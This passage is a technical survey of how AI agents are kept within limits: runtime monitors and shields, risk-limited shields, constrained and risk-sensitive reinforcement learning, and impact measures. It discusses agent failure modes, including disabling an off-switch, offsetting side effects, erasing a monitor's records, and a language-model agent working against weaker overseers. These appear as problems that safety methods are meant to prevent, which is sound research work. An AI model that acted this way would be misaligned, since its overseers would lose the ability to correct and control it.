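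Limits on information flow fail for a different reason. Suppose an office agent reads a file of salaries and then emails a colleague to propose a meeting at three o'clock. If the agent would have proposed four o'clock had the salaries been different, the time reveals something about them, even though the email doesn't mention them. Whether the email is a leak depends on what the agent would have written in other trajectories, and the monitor observes only one.

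A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as Schneider's example that a program may not send messages after reading a file. This prevents leaks by message, but it also blocks any harmless email the program tries to send after that. The rule works only if its designers have identified every way of sending a message, and Schneider warns that some of these may be deep inside the program. The monitor must also be protected from the program, which could otherwise erase the record of having read a file.

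Making a rule stricter never causes a safety property to be violated. For example, halting every program before its first step would enforce any safety property that an idle program satisfies. A proof that a shield enforces a requirement therefore doesn't show whether the agent can still do its job.

### Holding actions back

Many shields replace a forbidden action instead of halting the agent. Schneider argued that this makes no material difference to what they can enforce. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) showed that a monitor can enforce much more if it can delay actions. Its monitor, called an *edit automaton*, can suppress actions the program attempts and insert others. It can therefore hold the program's actions in a queue while the program continues as if they had been carried out, then release them once the whole sequence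 turns out to be acceptable.

One of their examples is a requirement that a program that does anything must eventually perform an audit. A monitor that can only halt the program can't enforce this, because an unaudited change violates the requirement until a later audit repairs it. An edit automaton holds back the changes until the program performs the audit, then releases them together with it. If the program never performs one, no change takes effect, which satisfies the requirement even though the monitor hasn't made the program perform an audit.

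Ligatti and colleagues define enforcement strictly. The monitor's output must always satisfy the requirement, and the monitor must not change a trajectory that already satisfies it. They prove that edit automata can enforce requirements called *infinite renewal properties*, provided that doing nothing is acceptable and that a program can determine whether any given finite trajectory is acceptable. Under such a requirement, an endless trajectory is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings are. The monitor can release its queued actions each time they complete an acceptable beginning. Infinite renewal properties include every safety property and some liveness properties. For tasks that always end, they include every requirement that can be judged from a single trajectory.

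Edit automata still can't enforce some requirements. Suppose a program runs forever and must eventually close every file it opens. If it always opens the next file before closing the previous one, it meets the requirement, but there is never a moment when all its files are closed. An edit automaton that waits for all the files to be closed before releasing the program's actions would hold them forever. It also can't enforce a requirement that a program eventually stop, because it can't distinguish a program that will run forever from one that needs a little longer.

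In practice, a monitor can't hold back an action if the agent needs an outside response to it. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of email. A monitor can't wait to see how the program uses the reply before deciding whether to send the message, because there is no reply until the message is sent. On the server, the monitor could apply deletions to a copy of the disk and let the agent keep working there, but it couldn't do the same with an order that needs a supplier's response.

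### Events that nobody can block

A monitor can observe some events that it cannot control. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) compares two rules for a system with a clock. The log-in rule forbids logins for three time units after a failure. The delivery rule requires the system to answer every request within three time units. Both are safety properties, but a monitor that halts the system can enforce only the log-in rule.

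The difference is which event breaks each rule. Only a log-in can break the log-in rule, and the monitor can prevent log-ins. The system breaks the delivery rule when the clock ticks a fourth time without an answer, and the monitor can't prevent that tick.

Basin and colleagues use this distinction to give necessary and sufficient conditions for enforcing a requirement by halting. Every violation must include an action that the monitor could have blocked and after which no continuation is permitted. A program must always be able to tell whether a finite sequence of actions is the beginning of a permitted one, and doing nothing must be permitted. If a finite automaton describes the requirement, an algorithm can check whether it is enforceable, though this may take a very long time. For automata with an unlimited memory stack, no algorithm can check every case.

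Control engineers had already studied the same problem in factories and other systems that change by discrete events. In the 1980s, Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham stated a condition that they called *controllability*. Let *L* be the set of all event sequences that can physically happen, *K* the sequences that the designers want to permit, and *K̄* all the beginnings of sequences in *K*. Let Σᵤ be the set of uncontrollable events. The condition is

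*K̄*Σᵤ ∩ *L* ⊆ *K̄*.

*K̄*Σᵤ is the set of sequences made up of a permitted beginning followed by one uncontrollable event. The intersection with *L* keeps only the sequences that can happen, and the condition requires each of these to be a permitted beginning too, so no uncontrollable event can lead out of the permitted set. The proof by Basin and colleagues relies on a condition of the same form.

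The server's nightly clean-up is an uncontrollable event. Suppose the designers permit the agent to skip the backup but forbid any sequence that destroys files without one. The permitted set then fails the condition, because it allows a sequence to begin with "skip" but not with "skip, clean-up". The designers have to remove every sequence that begins with a skip. A shield's backward search reaches the same result by marking the state after the skip as a dead end.

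Designers can always shrink an uncontrollable permitted set to a controllable one, and one controllable subset contains all the others. If two subsets are controllable, any beginning in their union belongs to at least one of them, and an uncontrollable event can't take it out of that subset. Their union is therefore controllable too, so combining all the controllable subsets gives the largest one. This is essentially why the shields of Alshiekh and colleagues can be both correct and minimal.

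The largest controllable set may still be very small. For the delivery rule, it contains no requests, because once somebody makes a request, time might run out before the system answers. A monitor that could answer requests itself would not need to ban them all.

### Accepting a small risk

Requiring zero risk can also make an agent nearly useless. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, simulated an agent in a 15-cell corridor with slippery cells and a pit. A shield that ruled out any chance of falling in allowed only 2% of the choices made by an agent that pursued reward and ignored safety. In a worse case, the satellite shield that Reed and colleagues built found no safe action at all. Designers may therefore prefer to accept some risk up to a limit, such as a 20% probability of harm.

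Schneider's condition is that a single trajectory must be enough to tell whether a requirement was met. A limit on the probability of failure doesn't satisfy this condition. One run shows only if the agent fell into the pit, not whether its policy carried a risk of 5% or 50%.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, proposed judging each action against the safest one available. For each action *a* in a state, they compute val(*a*), the lowest probability of harm the agent can still achieve after taking *a*. The smallest of these values is opt, the risk of the safest action. A *δ-shield*, where δ is a number between 0 and 1, allows *a* only if

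δ · val(*a*) ≤ opt.

At δ = 1, the shield allows only the safest actions, and at δ = 0 it allows everything. At δ = 0.5, it allows any action with up to twice the risk of the safest one. Because the shield judges risk relative to the safest action, it always allows at least one action, even when every action is dangerous. However, if the safest action carries no risk, any δ above 0 blocks every risky action. Heck and colleagues therefore also tested an additive version, which limits the difference between an action's risk and the safest action's risk instead of their ratio.

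A δ-shield doesn't limit the total risk. In an example using numbers from the paper by Heck and colleagues, an agent has three jobs to do in a row. For each of the first two, it can choose between a slow method with no risk and a shortcut with a 10% chance of destroying the data. The third job has only one method, which also carries a 10% risk. The designers' limit for the whole run is 20%.

Before each of the first two jobs, the slow method gives the lowest achievable risk, 10%. The shortcut raises it to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%. A shield with δ = 0.5 allows the shortcut both times, since half of 19% is less than 10%. An agent that takes it both times has a total risk of 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%. With ten optional shortcuts instead of two, the shield would allow all ten, and taking them all would bring the total risk to 69%.

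Raising δ to 0.6 would block both shortcuts, although the limit permits one. No value of δ allows exactly one, because the calculation is the same before each job and doesn't include whether the agent has already used a shortcut.

Heck and colleagues prove that for every δ and every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment in which one decision allowed by the δ-shield is enough to exceed the limit. For example, with δ = 0.5 and a limit of 20%, the shield allows an action with a 28% risk if the safest action has a 20% risk. The shield can also block an action unnecessarily, in an environment where no policy could exceed the limit.

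### Why no shield is both safe and fully permissive

A shield with a memory could count the shortcuts, but even it could not always provide both of the guarantees that Heck and colleagues consider. A shield is *safe* if it keeps every agent within the limit, whatever the agent's policy. It is *fully permissive* if it never interferes with a policy that stays within the limit unaided. When the limit is zero, an ordinary shield has both properties. They prove that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment in which no shield has both.

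Their example has a limit of 50% and translates easily to servers. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent to server A or server B. On either server, it can work carefully, which never loses data, or carelessly, which always does. There are four policies without further randomness:

| On server A | On server B | Probability of loss | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| careful | careful | 0% | yes |
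| careless | careful | 50% | yes |
| careful | careless | 50% | yes |
| careless | careless | 100% | no |

Suppose the agent that is careless on both servers chooses the careless method after the coin sends it to server A. The shield can either interfere or let the agent proceed.

- If the shield interferes, it must also interfere with the agent that is careless only on server A. Both agents have behaved identically up to this point, so the shield can't tell them apart. But the agent that is careless only on A is within the limit, so the shield is not fully permissive.
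- If the shield doesn't interfere on server A, it must interfere with carelessness on server B. Otherwise, the agent that is careless on both would always lose the data. But this means interfering with the agent that is careless only on B, which is also within the limit. Again, the shield is not fully permissive.

So a safe shield must interfere with at least one acceptable agent. The proof extends to other risk limits by adding a step before the coin toss. For a limit of 10%, the run could end safely 85% of the time, lose the data outright 5% of the time, and go on to the coin toss the remaining 10%. The total risk is then at most 10% exactly when the risk among runs that reach the toss is at most 50%.

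More computing power wouldn't help. To judge the agent's choice on server A, the shield would need to know what the agent would have done on server B, and it doesn't have that information. The proof would not apply to a shield that could inspect the agent's whole policy in advance. Schneider had noted that information about alternative runs makes an enforcement mechanism more powerful, but left open how much.

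Combining two controllable sets of behaviour always gives another controllable set, but the same is not true of sets that satisfy a limit on the probability of failure. For example, a shield that allows carelessness only on server A is safe, and so is one that allows it only on server B, but a shield that allows both is not. There is therefore no single largest set of permitted behaviour, and designers have to choose which acceptable behaviour to give up.

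### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

Heck and colleagues describe two simple ways to deal with the missing information. An *optimistic* shield calculates as if the agent would behave as safely as possible in every situation it hasn't reached, while a *pessimistic* shield calculates as if the agent would behave as dangerously as possible there.

The optimistic shield keeps a running total of the risk the agent has added:

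incurred risk = Σₖ Pr(*h*ₖ) · [*Q*(*s*ₖ, *d*ₖ) − *V*(*s*ₖ)].

Here Pr(*h*ₖ) is the probability of reaching decision *k* by the path the agent took, *V*(*s*ₖ) is the lowest achievable probability of harm from state *s*ₖ, and *Q*(*s*ₖ, *d*ₖ) is the lowest achievable probability of harm after the agent chooses *d*ₖ. The shield allows a choice if the total stays within a budget, which is the limit minus the lowest achievable probability of harm at the start.

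In the example with three jobs, the budget is 20% − 10% = 10%. A shortcut on the first job uses 19% − 10% = 9%. The agent reaches the second job with probability 0.9, so another shortcut would use a further 0.9 × 9% = 8.1%. The total would then be 17.1%, which exceeds the budget, so the shield blocks the second shortcut.

The pessimistic shield starts from the highest possible risk, 27.1%, and tracks how much of that risk the agent has avoided. It allows a risky choice only if the agent has avoided at least 27.1% − 20% = 7.1%. Doing the first job slowly avoids 8.1%, so the agent may then take a shortcut on the second.

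| First job | Second job | Total risk | δ-shield, δ = 0.5 | Optimistic shield | Pessimistic shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow | slow | 10% | allows both | allows both | allows both |
| slow | shortcut | 19% | allows both | allows both | allows both |
| shortcut | slow | 19% | allows both | allows both | blocks first shortcut |
| shortcut | shortcut | 27.1% | allows both | blocks second shortcut | blocks first shortcut |

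The optimistic shield gets all four rows right, but it fails if the agent chooses at random. Suppose the agent tosses a coin to decide how to do the first job and always takes the shortcut on the second. Its total risk is 23%, but the shield never intervenes because it counts only part of the added risk on each path.

The optimistic shield does much worse on the two servers. Carelessness on either server uses 50%, the entire budget. Since the agent visits only one server in each run, the total never exceeds the budget, so the shield never blocks the agent that is careless on both, and that agent loses the data every time. The optimistic shield is fully permissive but only *weakly safe*, meaning that at every step, what the agent has done so far is consistent with some policy that stays within the limit. The pessimistic shield is safe, but it blocks carelessness on both servers, even for the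 two agents that are careless on only one.

A *saturated* shield is a compromise that is safe but would become unsafe if it allowed any further policy. One saturated shield for the servers allows carelessness only on A, and another only on B. Others let the agent be careless with probability up to *p* on server A and up to 1 − *p* on server B, for a total risk of at most 0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 50%. Heck and colleagues prove that every environment and achievable limit has at least one saturated shield. The proof doesn't identify the best one, which depends on the work. If the careful method is much slower on server A, the designers would presumably allow carelessness there.

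One method for getting close to a saturated shield in practice starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then goes through a log of situations and the choices the agent made in them. It adds each choice to the permitted set if the most dangerous policy the shield would then allow is still within the risk limit. The order matters, because a useless choice early in the log can use up so much of the allowed risk that a better one can't be added later.

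The shield can also keep learning once the agent is at work, but only if it updates between runs. If it updated during a run, it could approve carelessness on server A after the coin sent the agent there, and it would also have approved carelessness on server B if the coin had sent the agent there instead. Each update would look safe, but the agent would be careless on whichever server it got and lose the data every time.

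### The measured trade-off

Heck and colleagues tested their shields on the corridor, two drone-delivery maps, and a device that had to serve as many requests as possible before its battery ran out. The *greedy* agents pursued reward and ignored safety, the *timid* agents had learned to prefer safe choices, and the *random* agents chose each available action with equal probability.

The table shows some of the results. In the last three columns, the first figure is the probability of harm and the second is the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed. "Built from a log" refers to a shield built from a million steps of the agent's behaviour.

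| Task and agent | Limit | Harm without a shield | Zero-risk shield | Additive δ-shield | Built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, greedy | 10% | 12.5% | 0%; 2% | 0%; 2% | 10%; 20% |
| Battery, greedy | 5% | 47.9% | 0%; 77% | 47.9%; nearly all | 5%; 85% |
| Smaller drone map, greedy | 20% | 24.0% | 0%; 21% | 24.0%; nearly all | 20%; 66% |
| Larger drone map, greedy | 20% | 91.2% | 0%; 16% | 13.9%; 92% | 20%; 74% |
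| Smaller drone map, random | 20% | 96.2% | 0%; 72% | 5.2%; 84% | 0%; 72% |

A designer can't know in advance how well the δ-shield will work. In the corridor it blocked as much as the zero-risk shield, and on the battery task it did not reduce the risk, which stayed at more than nine times the limit. On the larger drone map, however, it allowed less harm and interfered less than the shield built from a log. It also did better than that shield with the random agent on the smaller map.

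The shields built from logs always kept the probability of harm within the limit, as the proof requires. With greedy agents, the probability of harm often reached that limit. On the smaller drone map, the shield reduced it only from 24% to 20%, so a designer who sets a limit of 20% should expect that harm may be that likely. These shields did not help the random agent on that map, probably because it seldom repeats a whole sequence of choices and the shield approves choices separately for each history. A shield that judged only the current state allowed 81% of the random agent's choices, with a 2.7% probability of harm. In most other cases, ignoring the history made a shield less permissive.

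Shields that learned between runs were usually only slightly more restrictive than those built from logs in advance. The pessimistic shield was about as restrictive as the zero-risk shield, and the optimistic one offered no advantage over the additive δ-shield. Computing time was not a serious obstacle, since even the slowest combination in the main speed test handled about 700 choices per second.

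These tests favoured the shields in some ways. The shields had an exact model of every environment, and the largest environment had about 87,000 states. Every environment also had at least one policy that carried no risk, so the results are little evidence about cases such as the satellite. The share of permitted choices measures how much a shield interferes, not how well the agent does its job.

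For catastrophes, the period a limit covers matters as much as the figure. Suppose a shield guarantees that the probability of losing the data is at most 1% per task. Over 100 independent tasks, the probability of at least one loss could reach 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%. To keep the total at 1%, the designers would have to set the limit for each task at about 0.01%, or treat all 100 tasks as one long run with a single 1% limit.

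## Changing the ranking with penalties, constraints and impact measures

A shield observes one trajectory at a time, so it has to interfere with some agents whose overall risk is acceptable. Designers who can set the agent's objective avoid this problem, because an objective ranks whole policies, including what the agent would do in situations it never reaches. In the example with two servers, they could have the agent look for the most productive policy whose total risk stays within the limit. But they then have to rely on the agent to estimate the risks correctly and act on the ranking.

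### When a penalty works like a ban

When skipping the server's backup loses the data one time in ten, a penalty above 20 has the same effect as a ban. More generally, suppose that some policy carries no risk and earns *R*₀, that no policy earns more than *R*₁ before penalties, and that every risky policy has at least a probability *q* of causing the catastrophe. With a penalty *p*, a risky policy is worth at most *R*₁ − *qp*, so the agent will avoid all risky policies if

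*p* > (*R*₁ − *R*₀)/*q*.

For the server, this is (10 − 8)/0.1 = 20. Kushwaha and colleagues note that theorists can encode a hard rule this way, by making every violation lead to a permanent failure state with a heavy penalty.

Whoever sets the penalty needs bounds on the risky action's reward, the safe action's reward and the probability of losing the data. Suppose the designers set the penalty at 30 and later give the agent a tool that can wipe the disk for a reward of 100, with a 10% chance of losing the data permanently. The wipe has an expected value of 100 − 3 = 97, compared with 8 for the backup, and the penalty would have to exceed 920 to prevent it. A ban on every action that might lose the data would still prevent the wipe, however large its reward.

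Discounting can also weaken a penalty. If the discount factor is 0.99 and the loss comes 100 steps after the reward, a penalty of 30 counts as only about 11, and the agent skips the backup.

No reward can outweigh an infinite penalty, but such a penalty also prevents the agent from ranking actions that all carry some risk. Suppose the backup software fails one time in a million. Both options then have an expected return of minus infinity, so the agent has no reason to prefer the backup, although it is 100,000 times safer. An infinite penalty helps only if at least one action has exactly zero risk, which is true in many gridworlds but few real workplaces.

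Penalties that can grow without limit are nearly as bad. *Low impact*, an article in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a proposed penalty whose denominator could come very close to zero. An agent with this penalty would have spent all its effort reducing tiny probabilities of a vast penalty. To avoid this, the article says, a penalty must not grow faster than its probability shrinks.

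### Limiting the expected cost

Designers don't have to guess the penalty. They can decide how much risk to accept and let the training procedure find the penalty that achieves it. This is a *constrained* Markov decision process, which adds a cost *c*(*s*,*a*) to each action and sets a limit *d* on the total:

maximise *J*(π) subject to *J*c(π) ≤ *d*.

Here *J*(π) is the expected return of policy π, and *J*c(π) is its expected total cost. The usual way to solve the problem is to combine the two into a single expression called the *Lagrangian*:

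*L*(π, λ) = *J*(π) + λ(*d* − *J*c(π)), with λ ≥ 0.

For a fixed λ, the term λ*d* is the same for every policy. Maximising *L* is therefore the same as maximising an ordinary return with the reward *r*(*s*,*a*) − λ*c*(*s*,*a*), and λ is simply a penalty. Kushwaha and colleagues call it the price of violating the constraint. Many training methods improve the policy for the current price, then adjust the price by a small step η:

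λ ← λ + η(*J*c(π) − *d*).

The price rises while the policy costs too much and falls when there is room to spare.

Suppose the server's owners accept a 5% chance of loss. The agent can meet this limit by skipping the backup half the time, for an expected return of 9. The corresponding penalty for a loss is λ = 20, at which both options are worth 8. A higher penalty would make the agent always back up, and a lower one would make it always skip. At 20 the agent is indifferent, so the penalty alone doesn't determine how often it skips, and the training procedure also has to find the right mixture.

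The result satisfies the constraint, but it may not be what the owners intended. In half the runs, the agent takes a 10% risk with files it could have protected. The limit also applies only to the finished policy, because during training the penalty rises only when the agent exceeds it.

### Rare disasters and average costs

If the cost is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, the expected cost is the probability of catastrophe, so limiting one limits the other. This no longer holds when the cost adds up harms of different sizes. *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Cho and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car that can take two routes. The first has a lower average cost but a greater chance of a cost above 10. A limit on the average cost favours the first route even if a cost above 10 would be a catastrophe.

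Jung and colleagues instead limit the probability that the total cost *X* exceeds a threshold *d*:

Pr(*X* > *d*) ≤ ε.

This is equivalent to limiting a *quantile*. If ε is 1%, the 99th percentile of cost across runs must be at most *d*. Another option is to limit the *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, which is the average cost of the worst 1% of runs.

Consider three ways of clearing a disk, measured by the number of files they lose by mistake, with a limit of 10 files:

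| Method | Average loss | 99% quantile | Average of the worst 1% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always loses 4 files | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Loses 150 files in 1 run out of 50 | 3 | 150 | 150 |
| Loses 1,000 files in 1 run out of 500 | 2 | 0 | 200 |

A limit on the average allows all three methods and ranks the third safest. A limit on the quantile rules out the second method but allows the third, because the third method's disasters happen in fewer than 1% of runs. Only the limit on CVaR rules out both. Jung and colleagues suggest that an insurer would prefer CVaR, while a maker of self-driving cars needs the quantile to guarantee a maximum accident rate. If some accidents are much worse than others, the car maker has reason to check CVaR too, because a limit on the quantile can allow rare disasters like those in the third row.

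These limits are harder to train for than a limit on the average cost. The standard formula for improving a policy step by step requires the cost to be an expectation, which a quantile isn't, so Jung and colleagues derived an approximation. They also had to estimate the tail of the cost distribution, and fitted a flexible curve to it because an earlier method that assumed a bell curve could badly misjudge rare, high costs. Their agent met the limit after training. But any such estimate depends on having seen some high-cost runs or on a guess about the shape of the tail, and with a catastrophe that has never happened, it can only rest on a guess.

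### Putting safety strictly first

Designers could also use a *strict priority ordering*, which always ranks the safer of two policies higher, however much reward the other offers, and compares their rewards only if they are equally safe. Unlike an infinite penalty, this ordering still distinguishes a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-ten risk.

The drawback is that two policies are seldom exactly equally safe. If a second backup reduces the risk from one in a million to one in a trillion, the server agent must make it, then a third, and so on until the disk is full, and the reward for free space never affects the decision.

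A threshold solves this. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines an ordering that ranks policies by safety until they reach a required level, and by reward after that. With the threshold at one in a million, the server agent would make one backup and then continue its task.

Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward function can reproduce either ordering, except in trivial cases. A single reward can combine safety and usefulness only as a weighted sum, in which a large enough gain in usefulness always makup for a small loss of safety. They prove a similar result for attitudes to risk. An agent that maximises expected return prefers a 50% chance of 11 to a certain 5, because the gamble's expected return is 5.5. Economists would model a more cautious agent by transforming its total return so that further gains count for less. But whether to gamble then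 depends on how much reward the agent has already received, which a reward based only on the present state and action can't reflect.

These proofs concern the ranking of all policies. If the designers only want one policy to rank highest, a suitable reward usually exists, at least if that policy always chooses the same action in a given state. Skalse and Abate consider the full ranking more important because training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the mediocre ones correctly. Specialised learning algorithms exist for both orderings, so the goals are still achievable even though no single reward reproduces either ordering.

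### What a reward on single steps cannot express

Suppose two servers hold copies of the same files, and an agent visits first one and then the other. It should delete exactly one copy, and it doesn't matter which. The agent's state records only which server it is on. Let *x* be the extra reward for deleting the first copy and *y* the extra reward for deleting the second. Deleting either copy alone must earn more than deleting neither, so *x* and *y* must both be positive. But then deleting both copies earns *x* + *y*, which is more than deleting only one.

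Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove that Markov rewards cannot express every task, whether designers describe tasks as sets of acceptable policies, rankings of policies or rankings of trajectories. One task that no such reward can express is to always move in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a given task and environment or proves that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, no reward could express some of the sets, and this happened more often when the acceptable policies differed more from one another.

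Designers can handle many of these cases by adding to the state. If the state of the two-server agent records whether it has already deleted a copy, a penalty on the second deletion solves the problem. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) specifies that the limits of Abel and colleagues apply to rewards defined on the same states as the task. A *reward machine* adds the missing memory with a small automaton, much as a shield does. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that both reward machines and temporal logic can express some rankings that ordinary rewards can't. But in a deterministic environment, temporal logic can only divide deterministic policies into those that satisfy a formula and those that don't, so it can't rank three policies as good, better and best, as a reward can.

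Extra memory doesn't help with the requirement most relevant to dead ends. Skalse and Abate consider the instruction "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". The agent never has to return, but it must keep returning possible. Whether it does so depends on which transitions the environment allows, not on what happens along the trajectory. For any one environment, designers can write an equivalent reward by listing every state from which the start is reachable and penalising all the others, but the list would be wrong in a different environment. Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward works in all environments unless the requirement doesn't really depend on what is possible.

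Making the list requires the same kind of search through a model that a shield needs, so a designer who can do that search could use the result for a shield instead. The advantage of a penalty is that it can discourage the agent from losing possibilities but still allow some losses when the task requires them.

### Penalising lost options

*Impact measures* calculate such a penalty from the agent's own model of its environment, so that designers don't have to list every harm. They are meant to prevent *side effects*, which Krakovna (2018) describes in *AI Safety* as disruptions that the agent's objective doesn't require. Breaking eggs to make an omelette is not a side effect, but breaking a vase on the way across a room is, because the robot could have walked around the vase.

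Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent a reward of the form

*r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − β · *d*(*s*ₜ₊₁; *s′*ₜ₊₁).

The function *d* measures how far the actual state *s* deviates from a *baseline* state *s′*, such as the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing. The weight β has to be large enough to protect the vase and small enough to allow the omelette.

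The simplest choice for *d* is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. However, this penalty reaches its maximum at the first irreversible action, so an agent that has broken one egg or one vase has no reason to spare the rest. *Relative reachability* instead counts how many states the agent has put out of reach. Let *R*(*x*; *y*) be 1 if the agent can get from state *x* to state *y*, and 0 if it can't. (With chance involved, *R* is the highest achievable probability of getting there, and a discounted version also gives less credit for slow routes.) The measure is

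*d*(*s*; *s′*) = (1/|*S*|) Σ max(*R*(*s′*; *y*) − *R*(*s*; *y*), 0),

where the sum runs over all |*S*| possible states *y*.

Suppose a disk holds three files that nobody can restore after deletion. There are eight possible states, one for each combination of surviving files:

| Files deleted | States still reachable | Penalty for losing the baseline | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
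| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.875 |

The relative reachability penalty increases with each deletion, but by less each time. On a disk with a hundred files, the first deletion would make half of all states unreachable, and the last few would add almost nothing to the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues propose weighting some states more than others, which could correct this, but people would have to decide which states matter.

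*Attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, counts goals instead of states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions besides its main one. For each auxiliary reward *i*, *Q*ᵢ(*s*,*a*) is the highest return the agent could expect on that reward if it took action *a* now and then pursued nothing else. The penalty compares this with doing nothing, written ∅:

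Penalty(*s*,*a*) = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*,*a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*,∅)|.

The agent then maximises

*R*(*s*,*a*) − λ · Penalty(*s*,*a*)/Scale(*s*),

where the scale is usually the sum of the *Q*ᵢ(*s*,∅). If each auxiliary reward is for keeping one particular file, every deletion adds the same amount to the penalty before scaling, so the hundredth file counts as much as the first.

Turner and colleagues don't assume that the designers know which files matter. They argue that an agent's ability to pursue one goal tends to rise and fall with its ability to pursue others. For example, broken factory equipment makes it harder to produce almost anything, including whatever the designers wanted. An agent that stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals should therefore often stay able to pursue the right one, once the designers have corrected its objective.

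### What to compare the agent's actions with

Some baselines give the agent bad incentives. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a conveyor belt that carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent receives a penalty when the customer eats the sushi, because eating it is irreversible. The agent can avoid the penalty by taking the dish off the belt.

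Suppose instead that the agent has an *inaction* baseline, the state that would exist if it had never acted. The agent now leaves the sushi alone. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase is a deviation. The agent therefore rescues the vase, collects the reward, and puts the vase back on the belt to break. Researchers call this *offsetting*.

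The *stepwise inaction* baseline compares each action only with doing nothing at that step. Once the agent has rescued the vase, doing nothing leaves it intact, so there is nothing to offset. If the agent instead puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact a moment later. To catch this delayed harm, the penalty has to compare two simulated futures, one in which the agent puts the vase on the belt and then stops acting, and one in which it leaves the vase off the belt.

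Designers must also decide whether to penalise only losses of ability or gains as well. Suppose an agent is about to be switched off. Doing nothing would leave it unable to pursue any goal, so disabling the switch increases its abilities. A penalty on losses alone allows this, but AUP discourages it because it penalises all changes in ability. But penalising gains can also stop an agent from making improvements that people want, as Krakovna and colleagues point out.

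### Results in gridworlds and with language models

Turner and colleagues tested these choices in five small gridworlds, each with one side effect for the agent to avoid: pushing a box into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, or stopping a pallet on its way to a person. The agents' auxiliary rewards were random, and the designers never told the agents what counted as a side effect.

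| Agent | Box | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fails | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| Full AUP | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | passes | passes | fails | passes | fails |
| AUP, inaction baseline | passes | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| AUP, losses only | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
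| AUP, without simulated futures | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | passes | passes | fails | fails | passes |

Five random auxiliary rewards were enough to produce cautious behaviour, which supports the claim that an agent's abilities to pursue different goals are correlated. The failure without simulated futures shows how much the timing of the comparison matters. The agent had two steps in which to disable the switch, and a comparison that looked only one step ahead gave disabling it a penalty of 1 before scaling. Comparing disabling the switch with an actual shutdown gives a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at the experiment's discount factor of 0.996.

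The agent never finished its task when the weight λ was above 1. Reaching the goal ended the episode, and with it any chance of earning auxiliary rewards, so the net reward for success was 1 − λ.

Krakovna and colleagues ran similar tests and found that both relative reachability and AUP avoided the side effects in the box, vase and sushi worlds when they used stepwise inaction. But they chose the weight β separately for each world, using a score that reflected the designers' true preferences. A designer who could compute that score for a real task would have little need for an impact measure. Their agents, like all the agents in the table that simulated futures, also had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing. Kushwaha and colleagues list another benchmark for side effects, SafeLife, but gridworld tests in general don't show how an agent would get such a model of an office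 or a company's servers.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt AUP to language-model agents, which have no such model. They replace the auxiliary rewards with *overseers*, which can be smaller language models or simple safety checks. Each overseer gives every proposed action *a* a score *q*ᵢ(*s*,*a*), and the system picks the action with the highest value of

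*U*(*s*,*a*) − λ Σ |*q*ᵢ(*s*,*a*) − *q*ᵢ(*s*,*a*₀)|,

where *U* is the agent's own score and *a*₀ is a cautious default such as doing nothing. After each step, the system updates the weight by λ ← λ + η(ℓ − α). Here ℓ is the harm observed, from 0 to 1, and α is the rate of harm that the designers accept. They prove that the long-run average harm stays at or below α, even if an adversary chooses the situations, provided that a large enough λ eventually makes the system safe.

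The method was tested on a modified version of SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, where weaker overseers had to restrain a stronger agent that was deliberately working against them. It was also tested on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text-based games that record ethical violations. In both tests, the rate of violations closely matched the target, and in the games the agent kept most of its reward.

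This is good evidence that an impact penalty can work outside gridworlds when the harms are frequent and minor. The weight λ rises only after something has gone wrong, which is too late to prevent a catastrophe. If the target is 1%, a full violation raises λ by 0.99η, and each harmless step lowers it by 0.01η, so 99 harmless steps cancel the increase. As λ falls, the agent gets more freedom again, so violations settle near the target instead of at zero.

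### Objections to impact measures

In Arbital's grimmer example of offsetting, an AI system told to cure cancer with as little impact as possible might kill enough people to keep the death rate where it was. The stepwise baseline avoids this problem, since the killings would count as a new impact. However, it also discourages an agent from undoing its own changes. If an agent pauses a database to copy it, AUP penalises the agent once for the pause and again for the restart.

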